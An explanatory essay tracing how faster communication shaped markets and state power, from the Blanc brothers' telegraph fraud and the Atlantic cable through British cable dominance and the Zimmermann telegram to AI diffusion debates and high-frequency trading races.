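*The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (Standage, 2019) describes how the errors worked. The telegraph code had a signal that canceled the one before it, like a backspace key. The operator added a false signal that showed which way the Paris market had moved the previous day, and then canceled it. The clerk who wrote out the message in Bordeaux left out the error, so the government noticed nothing. But a former telegraph operator, who was watching the tower outside the city through a telescope for the Blancs, had already seen the false signal.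 One signal was enough because the brothers needed to know only whether prices had gone up or down.

Ordinary operators did not have the codebooks, so they could not read the messages they passed on. This kept state secrets safe, but it probably also helped the Blancs, since nobody along the line could tell that a signal made no sense.

The scheme lasted two years. In 1836 the operator in Tours fell ill and told a friend about it, hoping the friend would take his place. The Blancs went on trial, but the court could not convict them because no law covered misuse of the telegraph. In 1837 the government made it a crime to send signals without permission, by telegraph or any other means, punishable by a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs. The government also closed a private line that had carried stock prices from Paris to Rouen. Field dates the closure to 1834, after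 the scandal, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery in 1836.

The Blancs profited from what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge, at the expense of the people they traded with. François Blanc later ran the casino at Monte Carlo, and one of his daughters married a Bonaparte prince. It is unclear how much of his fortune came from the telegraph, since he and his brother had other businesses.

### Who used the electric telegraph first

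The electric telegraph sent pulses of current along a wire, so it worked at night and in fog. Samuel Morse's first American line, between Washington and Baltimore, opened in 1844. A Philadelphia broker had run an optical telegraph line to New York since 1840 to carry stock prices and lottery results. Field reports that Morse's invention put the broker out of business in 1845.

Brokers, commodity merchants and newspapers were among the first to pay for telegrams. The London Stock Exchange and its members were early customers of Britain's telegraph companies in the 1840s and 1850s. The French government opened its telegraph to the public in March 1851, and the first to benefit were people who followed the stock market, merchants and their suppliers, and news agencies.

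Railways also adopted the telegraph early, to coordinate trains. Trains running in opposite directions can share a single track if someone knows where each one is and can tell the drivers when to wait. The telegraph made this possible over long distances, so American companies did not have to lay a second track on most of their routes. Field thinks such uses saved hundreds of millions of dollars in equipment and construction.

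Field argues that telegraphing stock and commodity prices contributed much less to long-term growth. A trader would pay a lot to hear a price before a rival did, but the advantage disappeared once the rival had a telegraph too. A railway's message about a late train was useful even if every other railway could send one. Customers' willingness to pay was therefore a poor guide to the telegraph's value to society.

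### The Atlantic cable and the price of cotton

The cotton trade is a good test of Field's argument because cotton merchants wanted price news quickly and also had goods to move. In the 1860s they bought American cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to British mill owners. They had to guess its price on arrival, and their latest news from Liverpool was usually about ten days old. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes one October before the cable when demand rose in England, but New York prices did not respond until a steamship brought the news on the 9th. Prices then jumped, and merchants exported an unusually large amount.

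On July 28, 1866, a telegraph cable under the Atlantic began to carry messages between Britain and North America. It was the fifth attempt in almost ten years. One earlier cable had worked for three weeks, and a Boston newspaper had asked whether it was a humbug. Merchants could not have planned for when the cable would succeed, because that depended on the weather and on luck with repairs. This accidental timing helps historians study the cable's effects.

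*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) compares the year before the transatlantic cable with the year after, using daily reports from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*. The data cover 604 working days and include prices for the same grade of cotton in both cities, shipments from New York to Liverpool, freight costs, and the age of the latest foreign news.

| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
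|---|---|---|
| Age of Liverpool news in New York, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 percent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 percent. The drop in the average gap was the same after Steinwender accounted for transport costs and cotton supply and excluded four weeks in 1866 when trade had stopped. The rise in exports is less certain because the American Civil War had ended only in 1865 and cotton production was still about half its prewar level, though production was similar in both years.

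Steinwender also used smaller, accidental changes in the speed of news. Before the cable, wind and weather made some steamships faster than others, and the two markets moved more closely together when news arrived quickly. After July 1866 the cable sometimes broke down for a few days, and the markets again moved less closely together. A general recovery from the war would not produce this pattern.

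Merchants shipped more cotton when they learned that Liverpool wanted more, so fast news did more than let some merchants profit at the expense of others. Steinwender puts the gain at 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of it came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more. Timing mattered so much because the loss from a price gap grows with the square of the gap. A gap of 4 pence one day and none the next causes twice as much loss as a gap of 2 pence on both days.

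This suggests Field was too pessimistic about commodity prices, at least for goods that take weeks to deliver. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a one-time gain of 8 percent in a single trade, even a very large one, adds little to a country's long-term growth.

No merchant had exclusive access to the new prices, because the cotton exchanges in both cities had newsrooms where members could read them for free. The trade was about as competitive as if twenty firms of equal size had shared it, both before and after the cable opened. With that much competition, merchants probably had to pass much of the gain on to growers and mills. Private messages, however, at first cost £20 for up to twenty words, which was several months' wages for a laborer.

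### People who had lived on slow news

Kenneth Garbade and William Silber (1978), in *Technology, Communication and the Performance of Financial Markets*, found that differences in the price of the same asset between American cities narrowed soon after the telegraph linked them in the 1840s. The gap in the price of US government bonds between New York and London also narrowed after the transatlantic cable of 1866. Arbitrageurs profit from such gaps by buying in one market and selling in another. The first to use the telegraph could make large profits, but their trading closed the gaps, and each new user reduced what the others could earn. Unlike the cotton study, this one does not show that anyone produced or shipped more.

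Some people whose business was carrying news ahead of the mail benefited from the telegraph. In 1850 Julius Reuter used pigeons to carry stock prices between Aachen and Brussels, a stretch the telegraph did not yet cover. When the telegraph closed that gap, Reuter moved to London and opened a telegraph office that became the Reuters news agency. Daniel Craig, who had used pigeons to bring European news ashore from ships approaching America, became the chief agent of the New York Associated Press. Both men had customers and sources that were still valuable after the telegraph replaced pigeons.

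Merchants also stayed in business, but their work changed. For the first time, news crossed the Atlantic faster than cotton did, so a merchant could sell a cargo while it was still at sea. By the 1870s the exchanges had organized markets in futures, which are contracts to deliver goods later at a price agreed now. Merchants could use these contracts to protect themselves against falling prices, so they had less need to gamble on the price in Liverpool.

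Smaller stock exchanges did worse. In the 1880s direct wires connected the London Stock Exchange with those in Liverpool, Manchester, Dublin and other cities. The wires carried messages equally well in both directions, but London already had the larger market, where buyers and sellers were easier to find. More companies then listed their shares both locally and in London. One manager of the Liverpool exchange estimated that Liverpool sent London twenty times as much business as it got back.

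As price gaps shrank, small delays mattered more. In the early 1900s, traders in Liverpool who found the lines to continental Europe jammed sometimes sent their messages through New York, which was quicker even though the messages crossed the Atlantic twice. Trading firms today compete over far smaller delays.

### Western Union and the news agencies

The early users lost their lead as others got access to the telegraph, but the owners of the wires kept their power much longer. In Britain, the Electric Telegraph Company won an early monopoly by buying up inventors' patents, according to *De la télégraphie électrique mise au service du public*, a French work of the period. Competitors appeared in the 1850s.

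Western Union, which came to dominate the telegraph in the United States, began in 1851 as a regional company in Rochester, New York, when dozens of others were already competing. It bought smaller companies and signed contracts with railways that gave it the exclusive right to put wires along their tracks. In 1866 it absorbed its two largest rivals and became the only company with a nationwide network. Anyone could copy Morse's equipment once the patents ran out, but a new company needed complementary assets, namely routes and offices in thousands of towns. Customers also preferred the network that already reached the most places.

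Newspapers helped protect Western Union's position. A group of New York papers had founded the Associated Press in the 1840s to share the cost of gathering news. Under agreements made after the merger of 1866, the Associated Press got low rates and its members promised not to support rival telegraph companies, while Western Union stayed out of the news business. A new telegraph company therefore had trouble winning the largest newspapers as customers. Existing members could also usually keep a new newspaper in their city out of the Associated Press, and buying its own telegraphic news cost the newcomer far more.

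European agencies divided the market by country. Charles Havas had started an agency in Paris in the 1830s, and Reuter and Bernhard Wolff, who founded an agency in Berlin, had both worked for him. News was hard to protect once a newspaper had printed it. Primary Sources on Copyright describes how the Bordeaux newspaper *La Gironde* copied Havas reports word for word from a local rival that had paid for them. Exclusive territories gave the agencies some protection, at least against one another. In 1870 they agreed that Reuters would have the British Empire and much of Asia; Havas would have France, southern Europe and later South America; and Wolff would have Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. Each sold the others' news in its own territory. The New York Associated Press joined as a junior partner, and the cartel lasted until the 1930s.

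Western Union's owners were less secure than the company itself. The financier Jay Gould controlled several railways, so he could give a rival telegraph company the routes it needed. He built up one competitor, the Atlantic and Pacific, which cut its prices until Western Union bought it in the late 1870s. He then started another, the American Union. Western Union's share price fell, Gould bought many of its shares, and in 1881 the two companies merged under his control. Gould had entered the telegraph business more than thirty years after Morse, and he succeeded because he had money and railways. The merger left customers with one fewer telegraph company to choose from.

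### The election of 1876

The most serious charge against the telegraph's owners is that they helped decide the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat Samuel Tilden won more votes than the Republican Rutherford Hayes but was one short of a majority in the electoral college, with 20 votes in dispute. A commission of congressmen and judges gave all 20 to Hayes, by eight votes to seven. Critics accused the Associated Press of slanting the news in Hayes's favor, and Western Union of letting his allies read Democratic telegrams.

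William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of the Associated Press, was a partisan of Hayes and an old friend of his from Ohio politics. He had worked for Hayes's nomination, and during the dispute he helped arrange talks with southern Democrats. Hayes later gave him a well-paid job as head of the customs office in Chicago. Western Union's president, William Orton, was a Republican who had held federal office.

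The charge about telegrams is harder to establish. Congress demanded copies of both parties' messages, and Orton resisted before handing over about 30,000 of them in early 1877. Some of the Democratic telegrams reached Republicans and then the *New York Tribune*, which decoded and published them in 1878. They showed Tilden's nephew and others discussing bribes for electoral votes. No similar collection of Republican messages came out, and Democrats suspected that someone had removed them. The leak was damaging and probably selective, but it went through Congress and reached the public more than a year after Hayes took office. There is much weaker evidence that Western Union gave Hayes's allies useful messages while the result was still undecided.

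Republicans also did not need to spy to learn that the result was in doubt. By the *New York Times*'s own account, a Democratic official wrote to the paper on election night to ask for its estimate of Tilden's electoral votes. Its editors concluded that the Democrats were unsure, and Republican leaders telegraphed their allies in the disputed southern states to hold firm.

Friendly coverage may have made Hayes's claim look stronger, but many newspapers that received Associated Press reports were Democratic and printed their own party's side. Republicans controlled the state boards that counted the disputed southern votes and had a majority of one on the commission, which decided the result more directly than any telegram did.

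Gould faced a similar accusation in 1884, when election returns from New York came in slowly and crowds believed he was holding them back to help the Republican candidate. The Democrat, Grover Cleveland, still won the state by little more than a thousand votes, and with it the presidency.

### Public ownership and regulation

Britain responded to private control by buying the companies. *La législation télégraphique*, an 1873 article in the International Telegraph Union's journal, notes that an 1868 law authorized the purchase and an 1869 law gave the state a monopoly. The Post Office took over in 1870 and charged one shilling to send twenty words anywhere in the country. The number of telegrams more than doubled within five years. Provincial newspapers had campaigned for the change because the telegraph companies also controlled the news that the papers received by wire. The papers now had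 cheap rates and their own agency, the Press Association. Taxpayers paid for some of this, since the government had bought the companies at a high price and the service often lost money.

Public ownership did not give everyone equal access. The Post Office wanted income from the stock exchanges to help pay for cheap telegrams, so it let them have private telegraph offices and preferred access to public wires. In the late 1880s several provincial exchanges asked for direct wires to one another, to win back some of the business they were losing to London. The Post Office instead decided to protect its best customer, as a private company might have done, by ending direct connections between provincial offices that had no wire to the London Stock Exchange.

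The United States left the telegraph to private companies. A federal law of 1866 let them build along post roads and reserved the government's right to buy them out after five years. Congress debated dozens of proposals for a public telegraph but never used that right. State laws treated telegraph companies to some extent as common carriers, businesses that must serve all customers on fair terms. New York, for example, required companies to send messages in the order they received them, except for newspaper reports of public interest. Such rules stopped companies from sending a rival's later message ahead of a merchant's, but did little about high prices or Western Union's arrangement with the Associated Press.

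The Sherman Act of 1890 made it illegal to monopolize trade between the states, but the federal government did not use it to break up Western Union, and Congress did not bring interstate telegraph rates under federal regulation until 1910. The Associated Press met more resistance. In 1900 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled that the agency had to supply its news to newspapers without discrimination. The Associated Press gave up its Illinois charter and reorganized in New York, where the law allowed it to keep choosing its members.

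## States and the telegraph, and whether a nation gains by being first

### How Britain came to own the cables

Merchants wanted the telegraph so that they could hear news before their rivals. Governments wanted that too, but they also cared who else could send messages and who could read them. From the 1860s to the 1920s, Britain had more control over this than any other state because British companies owned most undersea cables.

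Undersea telegraph cables needed insulation, and the best material was gutta-percha, a Southeast Asian tree latex traded mainly through British-ruled Singapore. London also had plenty of investors. After the government bought out the inland telegraph companies, many of their former shareholders put the money into submarine cables. British firms built, laid and ran almost all the early cables, according to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*, and by the early 1870s the network reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. Much of it belonged to companies that the cotton merchant John Pender had put together and that were later known as Eastern and Associated.

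The historian Daniel Headrick reports in *Radio Versus Cable* that British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's submarine cables in 1908, American firms 19.5 percent and French firms 9.4 percent. These shares understate Britain's position, since many foreign cables came ashore in Britain or its colonies. In *Digital Chokepoints* (2026), Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache assembled data on every known international submarine cable since 1850 and estimated that 65 percent of telegraph messages in 1900 went through British-controlled cables.

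### Running an empire by wire

British officials often said that the telegraph had saved India. The colony had roughly 4,000 miles of line when Indian soldiers at Meerut rebelled on May 10, 1857, and marched on Delhi. The next day, telegraph clerks in Delhi warned the garrison at Ambala before the rebels took the city. The warning went on to Lahore, where British officers disarmed the Indian regiments on May 13.

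Historians who doubt that the telegraph saved India for the British point out that rebels soon tore down hundreds of miles of line across northern India, so the British relied on messengers for much of the war. London couldn't help quickly either, because no cable reached India and news of the rebellion took about six weeks to arrive. The early warning probably did help the British hold Punjab, but that falls far short of showing that it saved India.

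The rebellion persuaded the British government to support a cable through the Red Sea. The government guaranteed the investors' returns, so when the cable failed in 1860, taxpayers paid £36,000 a year for half a century. A reliable link to India came only in 1870. After that, London could supervise its officials abroad much more closely. Officials in places without a cable could still ignore instructions. In January 1879, for example, Britain's high commissioner in South Africa started a war with the Zulu kingdom that the cabinet had told him to avoid.

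Britain also used the cables against rivals. In 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand met a British force at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had a telegraph line to London and would not let the French use it. Porcellacchia and colleagues, following Headrick, write that he sent selectively gloomy reports of Marchand's situation, which Paris believed. The reports contributed to France's decision to withdraw, but France also had far fewer men at Fashoda and a much weaker navy, so it might well have backed down anyway.

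A year later Britain went to war with the Boer republics in southern Africa and banned telegrams in code or foreign languages south of Aden unless London had approved them. The ban also interrupted messages from France and Germany to their colonies, and both governments protested.

### Rivals lay their own cables

Germany had laid almost no submarine cable before 1899. It then paid large subsidies to a new company, which opened a line from Emden to New York in 1900. France also expanded its network, and much of the new cable ran along routes that Britain already dominated. Porcellacchia and colleagues looked for the same pattern among twelve cable-owning powers between 1850 and 2025. When the number of military threats in the world rose by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the dominant power (Britain until 1939, then the United States) built about 47 percent more cable,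 while those on bad terms built about 122 percent more. These are correlations, and a period of colonial rivalry could produce both threats and a need for new cables, but the researchers accounted for traffic on each route and the size of each country's economy.

A nation did not always control the cables its companies owned. After the United States took the Philippines in 1898, President William McKinley asked for a Pacific cable "wholly under the control of the United States." An American company laid the cable, but according to Headrick, Britain's Eastern and Associated controlled that company.

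Historians disagree about how much national rivalry mattered to the cable network. In *The Invisible Weapon* (1992), the main history of the subject, Headrick argues that cables served peace in calm times and became weapons of rival governments in tense ones. Dwayne Winseck and Robert Pike object in *Communication and Empire* (2007) that this overstates national rivalry. Cable companies formed cartels across borders, shared profits and raised money from investors in several countries, and governments often cooperated. The ownership of the Pacific cable supports Winseck and Pike, but the Boer War supports Headrick, because once fighting began, the British government could censor a cable on its territory whatever the nationality of its shareholders.

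### August 1914

In its 1898 war with Spain, the United States made at least 19 attempts to cut the telegraph cables around Cuba and the Caribbean, and it cut Madrid off from its forces there. Britain drew up plans to do the same to its enemies, and in August 1914 the Royal Navy cut Germany's cables through the English Channel to the United States, France, Spain, the Azores and Tenerife. Germany had spent heavily on its independent network and lost most of it almost at once. It retaliated by cutting the Baltic cables that linked Britain and France with Russia.

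Germany could now reach the Americas only by radio, which anyone could pick up, or through neutral countries, whose cables often passed through British territory. The British navy set up a codebreaking office, Room 40, to read intercepted messages. Luck helped its staff, because the Russians had recovered German naval codebooks in the Baltic. Britain needed these complementary assets, the codebreakers and the codebooks, to understand the messages it got from the cables.

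### The Zimmermann telegram

On January 16, 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram to Germany's envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, which might bring the United States into the First World War. If that happened, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, with generous financial support and German agreement that Mexico could reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He was also to suggest that Mexico invite Japan to join.

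Germany sent this proposal over the American government's diplomatic line. The Washington Times (2012), reviewing a book by the historian Thomas Boghardt, recounts that President Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House had persuaded the State Department to carry coded German messages without knowing what they contained. Officials in Berlin handed the coded text to the American ambassador at three in the afternoon and told him it concerned Wilson's peace efforts. It left Copenhagen by telegraph before eight that evening and passed through London on its way to Washington. Room 40, which was reading American as well as German diplomatic traffic, copied the telegram.

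The State Department delivered the telegram to the German embassy in Washington on January 19. The embassy in Mexico did not have the new code, 0075, so the staff in Washington put the message into an older one, 13040, and sent it on by Western Union.

Room 40 could read most of the first version but could not use it without revealing that Britain spied on a neutral country's messages. According to *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US government journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, the head of British naval intelligence, William Reginald Hall, had a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office who obtained a copy of the second version. It was in an older code that the British had mostly worked out, so they could fill the gaps. Its different date and heading also made it look as though someone had leaked it in Mexico.

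Hall's superiors waited to see whether the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. Wilson broke off relations with Germany on February 3 but did not ask for war, and on February 22 the British showed the telegram to the American ambassador in London. The Americans then found the coded original in Western Union's Washington office, and an official at their London embassy decoded it with Room 40's help. Wilson could then truthfully say that Americans had obtained and deciphered it. The Associated Press published the story on March 1. Many Americans suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted writing the telegram. Congress declared war on April 6.

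A German inquiry, dated April 4, concluded that a traitor was to blame. The investigators thought it improbable that anyone had broken the code, because a codebreaker would have left gaps, particularly in place names like Arizona, and the published text had none. They also noticed that the text had the date of the copy sent from Washington to Mexico, and they considered the embassy's code cabinet, whose combination nobody had changed since 1902.

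The cryptographic historian David Kahn thought that no other single act of codebreaking had consequences as enormous as the decryption of the Zimmermann telegram, according to Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017). His claim is probably true of the telegram's effect on when the United States entered the war. According to the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article, submarine attacks would very probably have brought the country in eventually, but the telegram greatly hastened its entry. A review of Boghardt's book, the Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013), likewise calls the telegram the trigger for American entry but not its cause. Britain's control of the cables gave it a chance to influence an American decision, but the chance was valuable only because German submarines were already pushing the Americans toward war.

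### How radio ended the British lead

Guglielmo Marconi opened the first transatlantic radio stations in 1907. Early long-distance radio used waves kilometers long and needed enormous antennas. Telegraph cables were more reliable, but a pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, compared with about $7 million for a cable, and was quicker to build. After World War I, every cable was full. By 1923 the Radio Corporation of America had 30 percent of the North Atlantic traffic and half of the Pacific traffic.

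Britain was slow to invest in radio partly because it had so many cables. France had few cables and wanted to avoid depending on Britain's, while the United States had the most demand and the most capital. By 1923, American long-distance stations had a total power of 3,400 kilowatts, French stations 3,150, British Empire stations only 700, and German stations 600. Headrick concludes that Britain had lost its predominance.

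In 1924 Marconi showed that the giant stations had been unnecessary. Short waves could reach Australia from England almost all day, with transmitters that cost a twentieth as much and used a fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office offered shortwave telegrams to Australia at four pence a word, a twelfth of the cable price. Within six months the service had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia.

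Eastern and Associated threatened to shut down. The government responded by merging Britain's overseas cable and radio services into one company, so that radio could pay for the cables, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year. The government wanted to keep the cables because they were much harder to tap than radio. They proved useful in the Second World War, when British messages sent by cable remained secret while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic. Britain could therefore still keep its own messages secret long after it had lost the power to decide who else could communicate.

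### Who can use a new weapon

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, offers a general explanation of why the first country to have a military innovation often gains less than a later one. It argues that who can adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganize to use it. Expensive weapons that fit existing habits favor countries that are already rich and strong, while cheap but disruptive ones favor newcomers, which have less to change. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few can copy it, and whoever masters it may keep the lead for decades.

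Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's best-known case. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But British admirals still planned around battleships, with carriers in support, and for most of the next two decades the air force controlled the navy's planes. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as the main striking force. After 1945 the United States kept a large lead because almost no other country could both afford the ships and train the pilots, crews and commanders to operate them together.

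Suicide bombing is the opposite case, since it costs very little. Al-Qaeda, a young organization, adopted it readily, while older groups such as the Irish Republican Army, which had established methods and supporters to keep, did not. The Catholic Church's slowness to publish popular pamphlets fits the same pattern.

Organizational capacity is hard to observe before the result is known, which is the theory's weak point. Horowitz uses indirect signs, such as an organization's age, how narrowly it defines its main task and how much it spends on experiments. These signs make the theory testable, but old organizations sometimes reform and young ones sometimes fail, so the theory is better for explaining why a lead was lost than for forecasting who will lose one.

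In a 2018 article on artificial intelligence and the balance of power, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which have many uses, rather than to a single weapon. He expected leads to be short if commercial companies drove AI's development, because rivals could buy or copy what they needed, and longer if military uses required specialized systems with no civilian market.

### Does a nation gain more by leading or by spreading?

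Britain still owned most of the world's cables when the United States overtook it as the leading economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks such cases show that people misjudge where national power comes from. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest gains the most, wherever the technology was invented. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other new technologies. Electricity is the standard example.

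The rival leading-sector theory holds that a country rises by dominating one or two new, fast-growing industries. Being first brings profits that competitors cannot match, the country invests them in the next advance, and its lead compounds. The IMF (2024), in a review of Ding's book, credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing this theory. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the research began as a search for lessons about AI in past industrial revolutions, and that the evidence kept pointing away from the standard story.

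| Period | Leader in the most celebrated industries | Country that came out ahead | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Britain | Machines spread through many trades |
| Second Industrial Revolution, late 1800s | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across manufacturing |
| Computer age, 1980s and 1990s | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers spread more widely, including in services |

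Ding's explanation is mostly about skills. A new technology spreads when many ordinary engineers know how to adapt it, so a country needs broad training more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. In Britain, workers could attend evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late twentieth century, American universities turned out large numbers of computer science graduates. Ding's statistical comparison of many countries also supports a link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers.

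Britain led in both respects, so its case does little to separate the two theories. The argument depends on Germany and Japan, which had the celebrated industries but did not overtake the United States. This is useful evidence against the leading-sector theory, but two cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the United States' great size and abundant resources.

### What the critics say

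*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, raises several such objections. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people, and that it then fell further behind because it avoided economic reform. Its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

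Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These figures must have been calculated on different bases, since Japan had about half as many people as the United States, and 85 percent per person would have put its total output at a little over 40 percent. The 71 percent figure presumably reflects the strong yen at the time. Ding is right that power depends on efficiency as well as size, but Kang's point about Japan's size still holds.

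Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and the benefits take decades to appear, much longer than a politician's term. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many different fields use a new technology's vocabulary in their patents. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask exactly which institutions help a technology spread, since otherwise anyone can look at a country where it spread and declare its institutions good.

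Some evidence, including the history of cables, also supports the view that early leads compound. Britain's head start in submarine telegraphy lasted about sixty years. American firms moved early into fiber-optic cables in the 1980s, and Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of international data now crosses at least one cable that an American company owns or partly owns, up from less than 20 percent in the early 1990s. But this is a different kind of power from the one Ding studies. Controlling a network lets a state spy on others or cut them off, though it did not keep Britain's economy ahead of America's.

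### The United States and China

The leading-sector view is common in discussions of AI. Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, for example, asked in 2020 whether China was beating the United States to "AI supremacy." Its proponents usually look at research spending, scientific papers and patents, where China has risen quickly. Ding looks at how widely AI skills and tools have spread, and concludes that the United States is better placed. By one of Ding's measures, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding again describes the contest as one of implementation more than innovation. Ding therefore argues that American policymakers worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, the main reason for export controls, and should welcome Chinese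 students who add to the supply of AI engineers.

Recent figures on adoption are hard to compare. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, against about 16 percent in China. The Chinese government's internet research center counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Microsoft starts from usage data for its own products, which are much less widely used in China, and the Chinese figure comes from a government that wants to report success. Victor Seow, another reviewer in Drezner and colleagues, had warned of this problem when he asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure.

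Even a reliable count of users would not test Ding's theory, which is about productivity across a whole economy over decades. China may also be changing course. In August 2025 its government published a plan, "AI Plus," to bring AI into most parts of the economy, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. That kind of goal fits Ding's theory, but China would also need enough engineers to meet it.

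AI could also break the pattern Ding found. Wei and Solingen ask whether it differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. Steam engines and computers spread slowly in part because people had to learn to adapt them to each business. If AI agents can do much of that work, a country would need fewer trained people to put AI to use, and access to the best models would matter more.

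## Algorithmic trading, 1980s to 2026

Brokers who used the telegraph in the 1840s profited from price gaps between cities until their rivals got it too. Traders still compete for such gaps, but their leads are now measured in millionths of a second, far too short for a person to act. Computer programs took over most trading on the large exchanges during the 1990s and 2000s, and a few of the firms that write them now earn more from trading than the biggest banks do.

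Some programs search years of price records for patterns that predict correctly slightly more often than not, then bet on a great many of them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies, as saying the firm is right "50.75 percent of the time." If each bet wins or loses a dollar, that edge is worth 1.5 cents a bet. After 10,000 independent bets, the expected gain is $150, and the chance of an overall loss is about one in fifteen. After a million, the expected gain is $15,000, and a loss is practically impossible. Real bets cost money to place and often lose together, so a firm needs cheap trading and many unrelated bets.

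Other programs are market makers, which continuously offer to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, compensates the market maker for being ready to trade with anyone.

The most controversial practice is latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it, and a firm with lower latency can act on a price change before slower traders can withdraw their quotes.

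### One race in numbers

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in New York. A market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.01 and to buy 1,000 at $99.99. Then the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, and anyone who sees the jump can work out that the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is now nine cents too low.

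The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and nine other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and because all ten firms have equally fast equipment, each has an equal chance of being first. One time in ten, the market maker cancels in time. Otherwise a rival buys the shares, and the market maker loses $90. On average, the market maker loses $81 per jump, and each of the nine rivals makes $9.

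The market maker has to recover that $81 from ordinary investors. It earns one cent a share, or $10 on a trade of 1,000 shares, so it needs about eight such trades to cover the loss from each jump. If only four such trades occur between jumps, it has to widen the spread from 2 cents to about 3.7 cents to break even.

If one of the ten firms buys a faster connection, it can win every race and make $90 each time. The other nine then have to buy one too, which puts all ten back where they started, except that each has paid for the equipment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off.

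In Hirshleifer's corn example, a trader profited from news that nobody else had. Here somebody profits even though everyone gets the news at the same moment, because the exchange has to put one message ahead of the others.

### What researchers found about the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this trade between Chicago and New York from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per opportunity stayed about the same, at roughly 0.08 index points per unit traded, and the researchers estimated the total at around $75 million a year for this one pair of products. The price gaps closed sooner but did not shrink, as gaps between cities had when more brokers got the telegraph.

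Firms spent heavily to trade faster than their rivals. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private $300 million fiber-optic cable project from 2010 that cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, the cable was too slow to compete with microwave towers, because signals travel faster through air than through glass.

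Ordinary exchange data record only the orders that succeed, so nobody could measure the race across a whole market until Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for nine weeks in 2015. Those records included failed attempts to trade or cancel, and contained 2.2 billion messages in total, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

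Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race a minute. Most often the winner beat the runner-up by only 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the runner-up's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading volume.

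The top three firms won about 55 percent of the races, and the top six won 82 percent. Those six did about 80 percent of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only about 42 percent of the quotes that others hit, so on the whole, money moved to them from other market participants.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that eliminating it would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. Their figures imply a total of about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide. That total is much less certain than the London results because it is based on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015.

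Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, used Swedish data to test whether speed makes firms profitable or profitable firms simply buy speed. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their colocation, the rented space for their computers inside the exchange's building, then traded more profitably. A firm might have improved its software at the same time, but this is still better evidence than a comparison of fast firms with slow ones, which could differ in many other ways.

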